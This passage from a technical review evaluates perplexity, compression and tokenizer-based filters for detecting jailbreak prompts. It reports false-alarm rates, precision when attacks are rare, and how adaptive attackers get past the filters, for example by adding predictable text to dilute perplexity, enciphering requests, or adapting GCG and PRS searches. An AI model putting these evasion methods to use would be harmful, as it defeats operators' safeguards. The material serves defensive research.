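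Al-Lawati and colleagues studied a different kind of attack, which searches for prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers and so use up the operator's computing time. The original version of this attack produces strings of characters from rare scripts. Tokenizers often split rare characters into pieces, which makes perplexity per token misleadingly low, so the researchers computed perplexity per character instead. The typical value was 1.9 for real user prompts and 38,000 for the attack strings. The perplexity filter flagged every attack string, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize harmful content, flagged 20% and a classifier for prompt injections flagged 32%. Filters based on meaning have little to detect in these strings because they contain no harmful request.

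In Hu, Wang and colleagues' comparison, the perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt aimed at Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the newer detectors matched that. SALO caught 85% to 97%, depending on the model, and GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients, caught 18% to 76%. On plainly worded harmful requests, SALO caught at least 98% and the perplexity filter at most 1.5%. Perplexity is almost no help in judging whether a plainly worded request is harmful. On XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless questions, a harmful question had a higher perplexity than a harmless one about half the time, which is close to chance.

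Even without a detector, the three models resisted 71%, 45% and 88% of the GCG prompts in this comparison. The 88% is for Llama-3.1-8B, so the filter could make a difference there for only about one prompt in eight. All these figures are for attackers who ignored the filter. Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to lower their prompts' perplexity, and some of those prompts got through.

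### False alarms on ordinary instructions

To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of instructions each filter flagged.

| Model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
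| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The number of false alarms ranged from about 20 to about 130, even though the prompts and the rule for setting the threshold were the same throughout. Each model scored how surprising its own input was, and its highest score on any AdvBench request became the threshold. A model that gave one of those requests a very high score therefore had a high threshold and few false alarms. This shows how erratic a threshold is when it depends on a single score. The windowed filter flagged more prompts than the plain one on three models and fewer on two, so the results don't show that windows are inherently more prone to false alarms.

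Content classifiers can raise fewer false alarms on the same prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions (1.4%) and 2.2% of a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. GradSafe and another detector, JBShield, raised four flags between them across both sets, but *HE-Guardrail* attributes this to permissive rules that also let more attacks through. Llama Guard's rate also depends on the prompts. The newer Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.4% of Al-Lawati and colleagues' user prompts.

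Much of the perplexity filter's disadvantage comes from where Jain and colleagues put the threshold. Alon and Kamfonas report F2 scores for two fixed thresholds, from which we can roughly estimate how much a higher threshold reduces false alarms. At a threshold of 400, the filter must have flagged about 270 of some 26,000 harmless test prompts, or 1%, while catching practically every GCG prompt. At 1,000, the false positive rate was roughly 0.2%, and the filter missed up to a tenth of the GCG prompts. These figures are estimates from rounded scores, but the higher threshold clearly produced fewer false alarms. Against attackers who ignore perplexity, an operator can raise the threshold a long way before losing many detections.

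### Code, other languages, typing errors and pasted data

A false positive rate averaged over mixed prompts can hide much higher rates for particular kinds of text. Code, mathematics, web addresses, foreign words and misspellings all tend to raise perplexity, but neither Alon and Kamfonas nor *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports what share of harmless code or non-English text a given threshold would flag. Jain et al., Mura et al. and Al-Lawati et al. each calculated their false positive rates on a mixed set, so the evidence on particular kinds of text is mostly about scores rather than error rates.

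A harmless typing error can raise perplexity far more than reversing a sentence's meaning does. In a small example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), scored with GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237. "This film is goodd", with one extra letter, has 1,045, which exceeds even the higher of Alon and Kamfonas's thresholds.

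A typing error raises the perplexity of a longer prompt less, unless the filter scores the prompt in windows. Suppose an error adds 10 nats of surprisal. In a 100-token prompt, it raises the average by 0.1 nats and the perplexity by about 11%. In a ten-token window, it raises the average by 1 nat and multiplies the perplexity by 2.7. A short window contains less ordinary text to dilute the surprisal, so both adversarial suffixes and innocent typing errors are more likely to exceed the threshold.

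The perplexity of pasted text depends partly on its subject. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) scored clean passages from two collections with Llama 2 7B. Passages from HotpotQA, a general question-answering collection, had a mean perplexity of 13.3. Financial passages had a mean of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9, which means that many scored far above the mean. A threshold that suits general text would probably cause many more false alarms for a bank's customers.

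*Luminol-AIDetect* reports a six-point rise in false positives with GPT-2. This is indirect evidence that users writing in languages other than English would get more of the false alarms, but it doesn't show how many more. The figure combines all the tests, and the task was to detect machine-written text, not attacks.

An operator has to measure the false alarm rate separately for each kind of text. *SelfGrader* (2026), which includes the perplexity filter among its baselines, tests guardrails on four sets of harmless prompts. A company could do the same with its own code, customer e-mails, spreadsheets and messages in each language it serves. If the rates differ widely, separate thresholds may help, but an attacker who learns that code gets a higher threshold can make an attack look like code.

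### Why harmful requests are a poor reference set

If AlpacaEval instructions resembled AdvBench requests, a threshold at the AdvBench maximum would flag about 0.2% of them. The plain filter flagged 6.3% on average, roughly thirty times as many. Real traffic probably differs from AdvBench even more, because AlpacaEval is a tidy collection of instructions.

Harmful requests in benchmarks tend to be single, correctly spelled English sentences that ask for one thing. They contain almost no code, tables, quotations or half-finished replies. Their harmfulness doesn't make up for this lack of variety. Perplexity barely distinguishes harmful questions from harmless ones, so recipe or travel questions in the same style would work about as well for setting a threshold.

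Long messages are a particular problem for a windowed filter because each chunk is another chance for a false alarm. A 20-token request contains two ten-token chunks, and a 500-token message contains 50. Suppose each chunk of ordinary text has a 0.2% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the chunks were independent, which is not quite true of real text, the filter would flag 0.4% of the short requests and 9.5% of the long messages.

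Long calibration prompts can cause the opposite error. Mura and colleagues' results for Gemma-7B seem to include an example. When that model scored its own input as a whole, with the threshold set to flag 0.5% of the harmless prompts, the filter stopped every successful GCG attack. It also stopped all 14 plain harmful requests that had succeeded without an attack, and every successful prompt from an attack that only replaces words with near-synonyms. Most of these were short, readable sentences, so the filter was probably reacting to their length or style, not to anything adversarial. If so, it would also have flagged many short harmless prompts, despite its nominal rate of 0.5%.

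Public benchmarks also become less reliable as reference sets over time. AdvBench has been online since 2023, and the training data of newer scoring models may include it. A threshold based on requests in the training data would be too low for requests outside it.

XSTest has a related weakness as a calibration set. Hu, Wang and colleagues argue that because its harmless questions are deliberately difficult, a 10% false positive rate there would correspond to a negligible rate in real use. That is plausible for SALO, which looks for signs of harmful meaning, but it doesn't necessarily follow for the perplexity filter, because questions with confusing meanings can still be short and predictably worded. Code or misspelled text could exceed the same threshold far more than 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that testing at one fixed rate does not replace trying a range of thresholds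 on a particular deployment's traffic.

### Precision when attacks are rare

The false positive rate is a share of harmless prompts. Someone who has to deal with the alarms cares more about precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, R the share of attacks that the filter catches, and F the false positive rate. Then

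$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a filter that catches them all raises 100 true alarms. At the average false-positive rate of Jain and colleagues' plain filter, 6.29%, it would also flag 6,284 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Its precision would then be 1.6%, and a reviewer would read about 64 flagged prompts for each attack.

Because the example already assumes that the filter catches every attack, only a lower false positive rate or a higher share of attacks can raise the precision. The table gives the precision for several combinations of the two, under the same assumption.

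| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts | 1 attack in 100 prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.29% | 6,290 | 14% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Half of the alarms will be real only if the false positive rate is about as low as the share of attacks in the traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the rate has to be about 0.01%. None of the tests above comes near that rate, and most used too few harmless prompts to measure it. At that rate, it would take about a million harmless prompts to produce 100 false alarms.

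Benchmarks understate the problem of false alarms when they contain as many attacks as harmless prompts, as the larger test sets in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* do. On such a set, a filter that catches every attack at a 6.29% false positive rate has a precision of 94%, compared with 1.6% in the example above. Alon and Kamfonas used a more realistic mix, in which just over 1% of the test prompts were attacks. Their scores imply a precision of about 57% at the threshold of 400, which would fall to about 9% with one attack per 1,000 prompts.

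An alarm can be useful even when it is probably false. At a 6.29% false positive rate and perfect detection, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/0.0629, or about 16. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, about 1 in 64 flagged inputs is an attack. This evidence is too weak to justify blocking a user but may justify a second check, which would need to cover only about 6% of the traffic. Human reviewers are a poor choice for that check at this volume. Alon and Kamfonas cite advice to keep false alarms low because people who see too many stop paying attention.

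The share of prompts that are attacks is usually unknown and changes over time. A public chatbot may receive thousands of attempts in the week after someone publishes a new attack and very few a month later, while a company's internal assistant may go a year without one. Precision measured during a wave of attacks will be higher than in quieter periods, even if the filter and its users stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents' actions.

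## Scoring prompts with a compressor

A file compressor can score a prompt without the language model that perplexity requires. Programs such as gzip run quickly on any processor and need no training, but they have no built-in information about language. gzip can shorten a text only by using patterns within that text, and most prompts are too short to contain many.

### How gzip measures a text

gzip works in two stages. It first searches the preceding 32 kilobytes for earlier copies of each string, and replaces a repeat with a reference that gives the distance back and the number of characters to copy. In "a rose is a rose is a rose", it can store the first ten characters as they are and replace the other sixteen with an instruction to go back ten characters and copy sixteen. The second stage, Huffman coding, gives short bit patterns to common characters and references and longer ones to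 rare ones.

The compression ratio is the compressed size C(x) divided by the original size:

$$\text{ratio}(x)=\frac{C(x)}{|x|}$$

The more a text repeats itself, the lower its ratio, whether or not it makes sense. Both low and high ratios can be suspicious. Random characters barely compress, while a row of 1,000 exclamation marks shrinks to about 30 bytes, a ratio of 0.03. A filter that flags only high ratios would miss an attack padded with repetition, so it needs a lower limit too, though that would also flag many server logs and pasted tables, which are repetitive.

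Compressed size can also correct for the effect of repetition on a language model's score. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes a test for whether a text was in a model's training data. The test divides the model's surprisal by the text's compressed size under zlib, a close relative of gzip. Without the division, a repetitive text could look memorized only because it is easy to predict. A perplexity filter could use the same correction for attacks such as GCG's unchanged placeholder, which had lower perplexity than ordinary prose.

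### Why 100 bytes are too few

Gzip compresses a 100-character English sentence with no repeated phrases to about 93 bytes, of which about 43 are overhead. Every gzip file has 18 bytes of header and trailer, and the table that defines the Huffman code takes roughly 25 more. The characters take about 50 bytes, at about 4 bits each.

Shuffling the letters of the sentence hardly changes its compressed size, because the letter frequencies stay the same and there were few repeats to break up. A language model would assign the shuffled text a much lower probability. Even without shuffling, the encoded size under a language model varies widely with perplexity. 25 tokens take about 13 bytes at a perplexity of 16 and 31 bytes at a perplexity of 1,000.

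gzip does notice random keyboard characters. A custom table would cost more than it saved on them, so gzip falls back on a built-in code of 8 bits per character, and the file grows to 120 bytes. But an adversarial suffix consists largely of pieces of words, whose letters are fairly ordinary, and it makes up only part of the prompt. If it raised the cost of half the characters from 4 bits to 5, the file would grow by about 6 bytes. A harmless web address could easily add as much.

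Measurements on short texts show the same problem. In *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) compressed short news texts from the AG News collection one at a time. gzip reduced them to only 78.5% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the gigabyte of Wikipedia in Delétang and colleagues' test. The compressor LZMA made them 7% larger.

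Subtracting one compressed size from another removes most of the overhead. A program compresses some reference text B, then compresses it again with the prompt x added at the end. The difference, C(Bx) − C(B), is the prompt's code length given the reference text. Because the compressor can reuse strings from B, common words and phrases add less to the compressed size than strange ones. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes this subtraction, with the earlier conversation as the reference text, to estimate how much complexity each message adds. Its main method uses a language model instead.

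### Distance to labeled examples

Normalized compression distance, or NCD, measures how different two texts are from how much compressing them together saves:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-m}{M}$$

xy is the two texts joined end to end, m is the smaller of their separate compressed sizes, and M is the larger. The distance is near 0 if the second text repeats the first, because C(xy) is then barely larger than C(x), and near 1 if the texts share nothing. The 2026 survey by Hurwitz and colleagues illustrates this with a toy compressor. The strings "ababa" and "babab" each compress to 4 bytes alone and to 5 bytes when joined, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. The string "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 bytes when joined with "ababa", so their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

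An operator can turn the distance into a classifier by collecting example prompts labeled as attacks or harmless. The program computes the NCD between a new prompt and every example, finds the k nearest examples, and assigns the label that most of them have. This method needs no training, but classifying each new prompt takes one compression per example.

A faster method joins all the examples of each class i into one reference text Bᵢ and picks the class that gives the prompt the shortest code length:

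$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\min_i\,\big[C(B_i x)-C(B_i)\big]$$

With two classes, this takes two compressions per prompt, because the program can compute the sizes of the reference texts in advance. gzip is a poor choice because it can refer back only 32 kilobytes, or about 330 prompts of 100 bytes, so examples farther back don't affect the result. Zstandard avoids this limit by building a dictionary from each class beforehand.

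Security researchers used compression this way long before chatbots. In *Analyzing Worms and Network Traffic using Compression* (2005), Wehner detected some anomalies by how well network sessions compressed, and new variants of old attacks by how similar the sessions were to known intrusions. Comparing prompts with known attacks should also work on handwritten jailbreaks that users copy from one another and change slightly. It should work less well on adversarial suffixes, because each new search can produce a string that shares little with earlier ones.

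Overhead also distorts NCD, because much of the apparent similarity between short prompts comes from their shared file format. Two unrelated sentences like the one above, each 93 bytes when compressed, take about 143 bytes when joined, because they need only one header and roughly one table. The distance is then (143 − 93)/93, or 0.54, whereas without overhead it would be 1. If the sentences shared a 30-character phrase, the joined text would compress to about 12 fewer bytes, and the distance would fall only to 0.41.

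With even shorter texts, NCD stops behaving like a distance. *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification* (Meyers, MacSween and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples for three compressors. With gzip, the distance from "A" to itself is 0.05, because one letter takes 21 bytes and two take 22. The distance from "AAAA" to itself is −0.04, and the distance between "AA" and "BAA" is 0.13 in one order and 0.04 in the other. Such errors can put the nearest neighbors in the wrong order. Meyers and colleagues suggest setting the distance between identical texts to 0 and averaging the distances from the two orders or always sorting the texts first.

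The tests of NCD covered spam and non-spam text messages, social media posts by suspected bots, and two kinds of network and system logs. NCD did about as well as edit distance and other simple string distances, and sometimes better. The test data had balanced classes, however, so the results don't show how many false alarms NCD would raise if attacks were rare.

### Which choices matter, and where compression does well

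The 2026 survey describes any compression classifier by four choices: the compressor, the reference text it processes first, the quantity computed from the compressed sizes, and the rule that turns that quantity into a label. Hurwitz and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by starting from gzip, NCD and the single nearest neighbor, then varying the choices on news articles, Android malware and images of handwritten digits.

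With the same amount of training data, the best combination improved accuracy over this starting point by 1.3 percentage points on malware, 17 on news and 62 on images. The gain on images came from combining two pictures by adding their pixels instead of joining the files end to end. Adding pixels has no obvious counterpart for prompts. Making zstandard search harder for repeats helped in 82 of 110 configurations, but by only 1.6 points on average.

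They also compared compression with ordinary classifiers, which used counts of words and word pairs for news and counts of four-byte sequences for malware. The table shows the percent accuracy of the best configuration of each approach.

| Data | Training examples | Compression | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1 per class | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| News articles | 10 per class | 51.3 | 50.9 |
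| News articles | 1,000 in total | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| News articles | Full collection | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Malware | 1 per class | 39.6 | 18.1 |
| Malware | 10 per class | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Malware | 1,000 in total | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| Malware | Full collection | 93.6 | 85.2 |

Compression had a clear advantage on malware and almost none on text. Hurwitz and colleagues attribute this to the lack of very good features for classifying program files, which makes a compressor's ability to find repeated byte strings of any length valuable. Text already comes divided into words, which can serve as features. After gzip had attracted wide attention as a text classifier, *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) showed that distances based on word counts could beat it, and that a simple classifier trained on the same counts did better still.

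Prompts are mostly text, so an operator who has labeled attacks should probably try word counts before NCD. The compression methods took about a millisecond or less per news article, but counting words is also fast, so speed is not much of a reason to prefer compression.

### Better compressors, worse classifiers

If NCD works by finding shared information, a better compressor should give better distances. Language models compress text far better than gzip, so in 2024 Hurwitz and colleagues used them in the NCD formula. They turned RWKV, a small language model with 169 million parameters, into a compressor using arithmetic coding, and classified texts by their nearest neighbors among 5 to 100 labeled examples per class.

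RWKV compressed AG News to 24.8% of its original size, while gzip compressed it to 78.5%. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, RWKV reached 24.8% and gzip 82.4%. Yet RWKV classified texts more accurately than gzip only on AG News. It did about equally well on a third collection, 20News, and worse on DBpedia. GPT-2 and OPT, two other small models, showed the same pattern on the two collections used to test them. Each trial used only 100 test texts, but the results differ clearly enough across collections to rule out a simple link between compression and accuracy. A 2025 follow-up that included Llama 3 is subtitled "Better compression yet worse accuracy".

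According to the survey, this is probably because joining two texts produces a sequence unlike the model's training data. gzip can save space wherever the second text repeats a string from the first. A language model saves space only if the first text makes the tokens in the second more probable, and an abrupt change of subject may prevent that even when the two texts are related.

For a filter, there is little reason to combine the two methods. A language model can score a prompt directly in one pass, while NCD requires a pass for every labeled example and may give a worse answer.

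### Characters per token

A tokenizer is a compressor. Its developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a large collection of text. The average number of characters per token measures how well a text fits that vocabulary. Because the vocabulary already exists, each prompt needs no stored table, and the score works on texts far too short for gzip.

In an example from *CASHEWS* (2026), which prepares program code for malware detection by language models, "Hello World" takes 2 tokens, or 5.5 characters per token. The shorter string "_0x50e6", typical of deliberately obscured JavaScript, takes 6 tokens, or about 1.2 characters each.

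*Broken-Token*, by Zychlinski and Kainan, uses this score to detect enciphered prompts. Attackers encode a harmful request because the model may decode it while a content filter can't. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 GPT-4o tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

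Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: binary digits, Base64 (a common encoding for files), a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the originals from all the encoded versions.

| Tokenizer | Flag below this many characters per token | Accuracy, all encodings | Accuracy, reversed text | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
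|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from the error rates. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on the four encodings other than reversed text, which suggests that the same plain prompts were misclassified every time. Since plain prompts made up half of each test, the share of them flagged is about twice the error rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an encoded attack, a filter that caught every attack but also flagged 0.8% of plain prompts would have a precision of only 11%.

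The method worked on strings as short as about three tokens, so it can be applied in a sliding window. Zychlinski and Kainan show a five-token window finding an encoded passage inside ordinary text. Windows suit tokenizers because an edit mostly affects nearby tokens. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) found that small edits change a tokenizer's output very little but change gzip's output a great deal.

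Perplexity from small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models did not clearly separate the same plain and encoded prompts. One probable reason is that some encodings use very few symbols. A long string of binary digits doesn't look like human writing, but its next token is fairly easy to guess, so its perplexity can be low.

The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. They also encoded ordinary prompts rather than real attacks, although this matters less because the score ignores meaning. In practice, the filter can also mistake ordinary Chinese and Arabic for encoded text, because both have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan propose also running GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese character into several fragments and so shows that the text is not in the Latin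 alphabet. The filter can then exempt such text, but it has no test for enciphered Chinese or Arabic. Harmless prompts that contain file hashes, access keys or obfuscated code would also trigger the filter, particularly with a short window.

*Broken-Token* did not test adversarial suffixes, and there is reason to doubt that its method would catch them. Many of the tokens available to GCG are complete words, so a suffix can have an ordinary number of characters per token even when the sequence is very improbable. Perplexity and characters per token therefore catch different attacks, and adding the characters-per-token check takes almost no extra computation because the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

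### Compressibility of real jailbreaks

There appears to be no published test of gzip or NCD as a detector of jailbreak prompts. The closest evidence is in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, by Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025). They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and analyzed a sample of about 104,000. Among other things, they measured tokens per byte and the compression ratio under LZW, another dictionary compressor.

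They divided the conversations into normal ones, failed jailbreaks and successful jailbreaks, and the groups overlapped heavily on every measure. The LZW ratio was one of only three measures with more than a negligible difference, and that was between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The effect size was −0.16, so someone telling the two apart by compressibility alone would be right about 58% of the time. The difference in tokens per byte, which is nearly the inverse of characters per token, was negligible.

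Compressibility differed more between the two DEF CON collections, with an effect size of 0.39, even though both came from the same community at consecutive conferences. A threshold set on the first event's prompts could therefore have been badly wrong for the second's, for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking.

The labels limit what we can conclude about attacks from these results. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition could include an insulting joke but would miss a polite request that succeeded in getting dangerous instructions. The data also consists mainly of messages people typed themselves. The results are good evidence that compressibility doesn't identify toxic conversations in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence about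 machine-made suffixes or encoded text.

### Shortening a prompt to expose its intent

Prompt compression can also mean deleting words, usually to save computing time. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of compression as a defense. It relies on a model trained to recognize which words carry the user's request, and doesn't measure information content.

That model, a small neural network, estimates the probability that each word is worth keeping and drops words at 0.5 or below. For example, it reduces a long role-play about a character in a detective novel to a one-line request for a plan to sell illegal goods. The defense adds this line to the system prompt as a statement of what the user wants and leaves the user's message unchanged. The protected model then decides whether to refuse. Li and colleagues trained the compressor on 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts,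 a little over half of them harmless, which they produced with other language models.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete, against four kinds of jailbreak. The method cut the average attack success rate from 35% to 1%, while a perplexity filter cut it only to 21%. The filter stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but an attack that combines a handwritten template with a randomly searched suffix still succeeded 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

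SecurityLingua added an average of 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt and caused no refusals on four sets of ordinary test questions. The perplexity filter rejected 8.3% of those questions on average, and 18.6% of those in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed to make the network discard the harmful words or keep misleading ones.

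## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

A perplexity filter easily catches suffixes made without regard to perplexity, but an attacker who knows about the filter can search for a prompt that passes it. Researchers have tested filters against such adaptive attackers since 2023. In the first tests, attackers could lower a prompt's perplexity only by making the attack less effective. Later attackers got past filters that score the whole prompt with almost no drop in success rate, and past filters that score it in windows with a moderate drop.

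### What a fair test requires

Before the attack begins, the tester has to fix the filter's scoring model, any text placed before the prompt, the window length and the threshold, and state the resulting false positive rate. The attacker then learns all of this. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's weights, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only its replies. Most people attacking a commercial chatbot see only its replies. But if the filter uses GPT-2, they can download that model and compute every score exactly.

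The attack has to target the filter and the model together. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) applies a windowed perplexity filter to the target model's prompts during the search as well as in the final evaluation, so a blocked prompt counts as a failure in the search. This attacker learns only whether a prompt passed. The test is stricter if the attacker can also compute the perplexity score, because they then know how far each candidate is from the threshold.

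The test should report the share of attempts that both pass the filter and produce a harmful answer. Separate rates for each are not enough, because if half the prompts pass and half produce a harmful answer, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to half. The test also needs two baselines: the attack's success rate without the filter, and the success rate of the plain request without any attack.

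The attacker's computing budget matters because a failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found nothing. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of their cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Resisting a single automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defense is robust. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

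### How far a threshold shrinks the search

A perplexity threshold limits how many strings an attacker can use. If a string of L tokens has a perplexity of at most P, its probability under the scoring model is at least 1/P^L. The probabilities of all strings of L tokens add up to 1, so no more than P^L of them can be that probable:

$$\#\{x:\mathrm{PPL}(x)\le P\}\;\le\;P^{L}$$

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. At most 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, of them have a perplexity of 100 or less. A filter with that threshold leaves the attacker at most one string in 10⁵⁰, as if there were 100 choices for each token instead of 32,000.

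Some attacks may still remain, because the bound is on the number of all strings below the threshold, not just attacks. Suppose attacks are spread evenly among strings. If one string in 10³⁰ is a working attack, up to 10¹⁰ attacks could remain below the threshold. If only one in 10⁴⁵ is, there are probably none. Nobody knows the true share, and an even spread is unlikely, since some attacks, such as handwritten jailbreaks, are quite predictable text.

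The size of the space is also a poor guide to how hard the search is. With its usual settings, GCG examines about 256,000 candidates, a negligible part of either 10⁹⁰ or 10⁴⁰. It succeeds because it uses gradients to find promising substitutions. A threshold makes the search harder if it removes most of those substitutions, but easier if it mainly removes useless ones.

The bound on how many suffixes can pass is also much weaker when the filter scores the whole prompt. A perplexity threshold of 100 allows an average of about 4.6 nats per token. If a 40-token request averages 3 nats per token, a 20-token suffix after it can average 7.8, and the bound rises from 10⁴⁰ to about 10⁶⁸. With 400 tokens of ordinary text before the suffix, the bound exceeds the total number of possible suffixes, so it no longer limits how many can pass.

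### Two early tests

In 2023, Jain and colleagues added the suffix's perplexity to what GCG minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is the original loss, and α sets how much weight the search gives to low perplexity. The experiment tested values of α from 0 to 1 on 100 harmful requests. At α = 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, requests with the suffixes succeeded about as rarely as requests with no suffix, and at higher weights they succeeded even less often.

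At the same weight, suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 34% for 5 tokens and 32% for 20. The 10-token suffixes also passed the ten-token windowed filter most often, 32% of the time. These are separate rates, so the share of attempts that both passed the filter and succeeded could be anywhere from 0 to 32%. It would be about 17% if the two were independent.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held even against an informed attacker, "with currently available optimizers". That qualification mattered because the test favored the filter in two ways. GCG was a fairly weak search, and the added term kept pushing perplexity down after a prompt was already below the threshold, which weakened the attack without helping it pass the filter.

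In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) deliberately simplified the definition of harm by counting an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". This removes any argument over whether an answer is harmful, so a failure can only come from the defense. They wrote questions that invite the word and trained three models to avoid it. All three always avoided it on the test questions.

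They then added a filter based on perplexity and length, following Alon and Kamfonas. It stopped every prompt with an ordinary GCG suffix. Against prompts adapted to the filter, the defense succeeded 0% of the time on a fine-tuned Llama, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama 2. Almost all the adapted prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions.

Kim and colleagues put very predictable text at the start of each prompt, which lowered the average perplexity of the whole prompt but left the suffixes as strange as before. They argued that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack, but their evidence covers only whole-prompt scores. They did not test a windowed filter, which would still have had a stretch of gibberish to detect. The experiment does show that whole-prompt perplexity gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows that predictable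 text lowers the average.

Their more general argument also applies to windowed filters. An input filter flags prompts based on a property that only correlates with harm, so an attacker can look for prompts where the correlation fails. Making the filter more accurate on known attacks does not remove those prompts.

### A filter built from word-pair counts

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran the most thorough adaptive test of a windowed filter. They wanted a common standard for comparing attacks, so they needed a score that did not depend on the model under attack. Their scoring model is a table of how often each pair of adjacent tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. With C for a count in that text and V for the vocabulary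 size, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$p(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)+1}{C(w_{n-1})+V}$$

Adding 1 to each count gives pairs that never occur a nonzero probability. If a token occurs a billion times and a second token never follows it, that pair has a probability of about one in a billion, or a surprisal of 20.7 nats. A lookup table needs no GPU, and anyone can see which pairs raised a score and what kind of text they usually come from. Longer sequences of tokens worked less well because too many harmless ones never occurred in the counted text.

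The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and blocks the prompt if any window has a perplexity above 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold to pass 99.9% of natural text, and it passed about the same share of a separate collection of instructions. The threshold is very lenient, since the seven pairs in a window can have a total surprisal of 73.9 nats, enough for three pairs like the one above if the other four are ordinary. It also exceeds the vocabulary size, so the counting bound guarantees nothing here. The filter still blocks most random strings, because their perplexity is even higher.

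False alarms are far more common in some languages than in English. The filter blocked 0.3% of 300 harmful requests in English, but 29% of their German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It blocked at most 1% of the Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese translations, perhaps because the tokenizer splits text in those scripts into short pieces that follow one another predictably.

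Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models released in 2023 and 2024, using the same 300 requests. The strongest was PRS, which puts the request in a handwritten template and uses random search to find a suffix. GCG and PRS don't optimize for readability, while AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST produce fluent text from the start. The researchers adapted each attack by making its search reject candidates that the filter would block. The table shows average success rates in percent.

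| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
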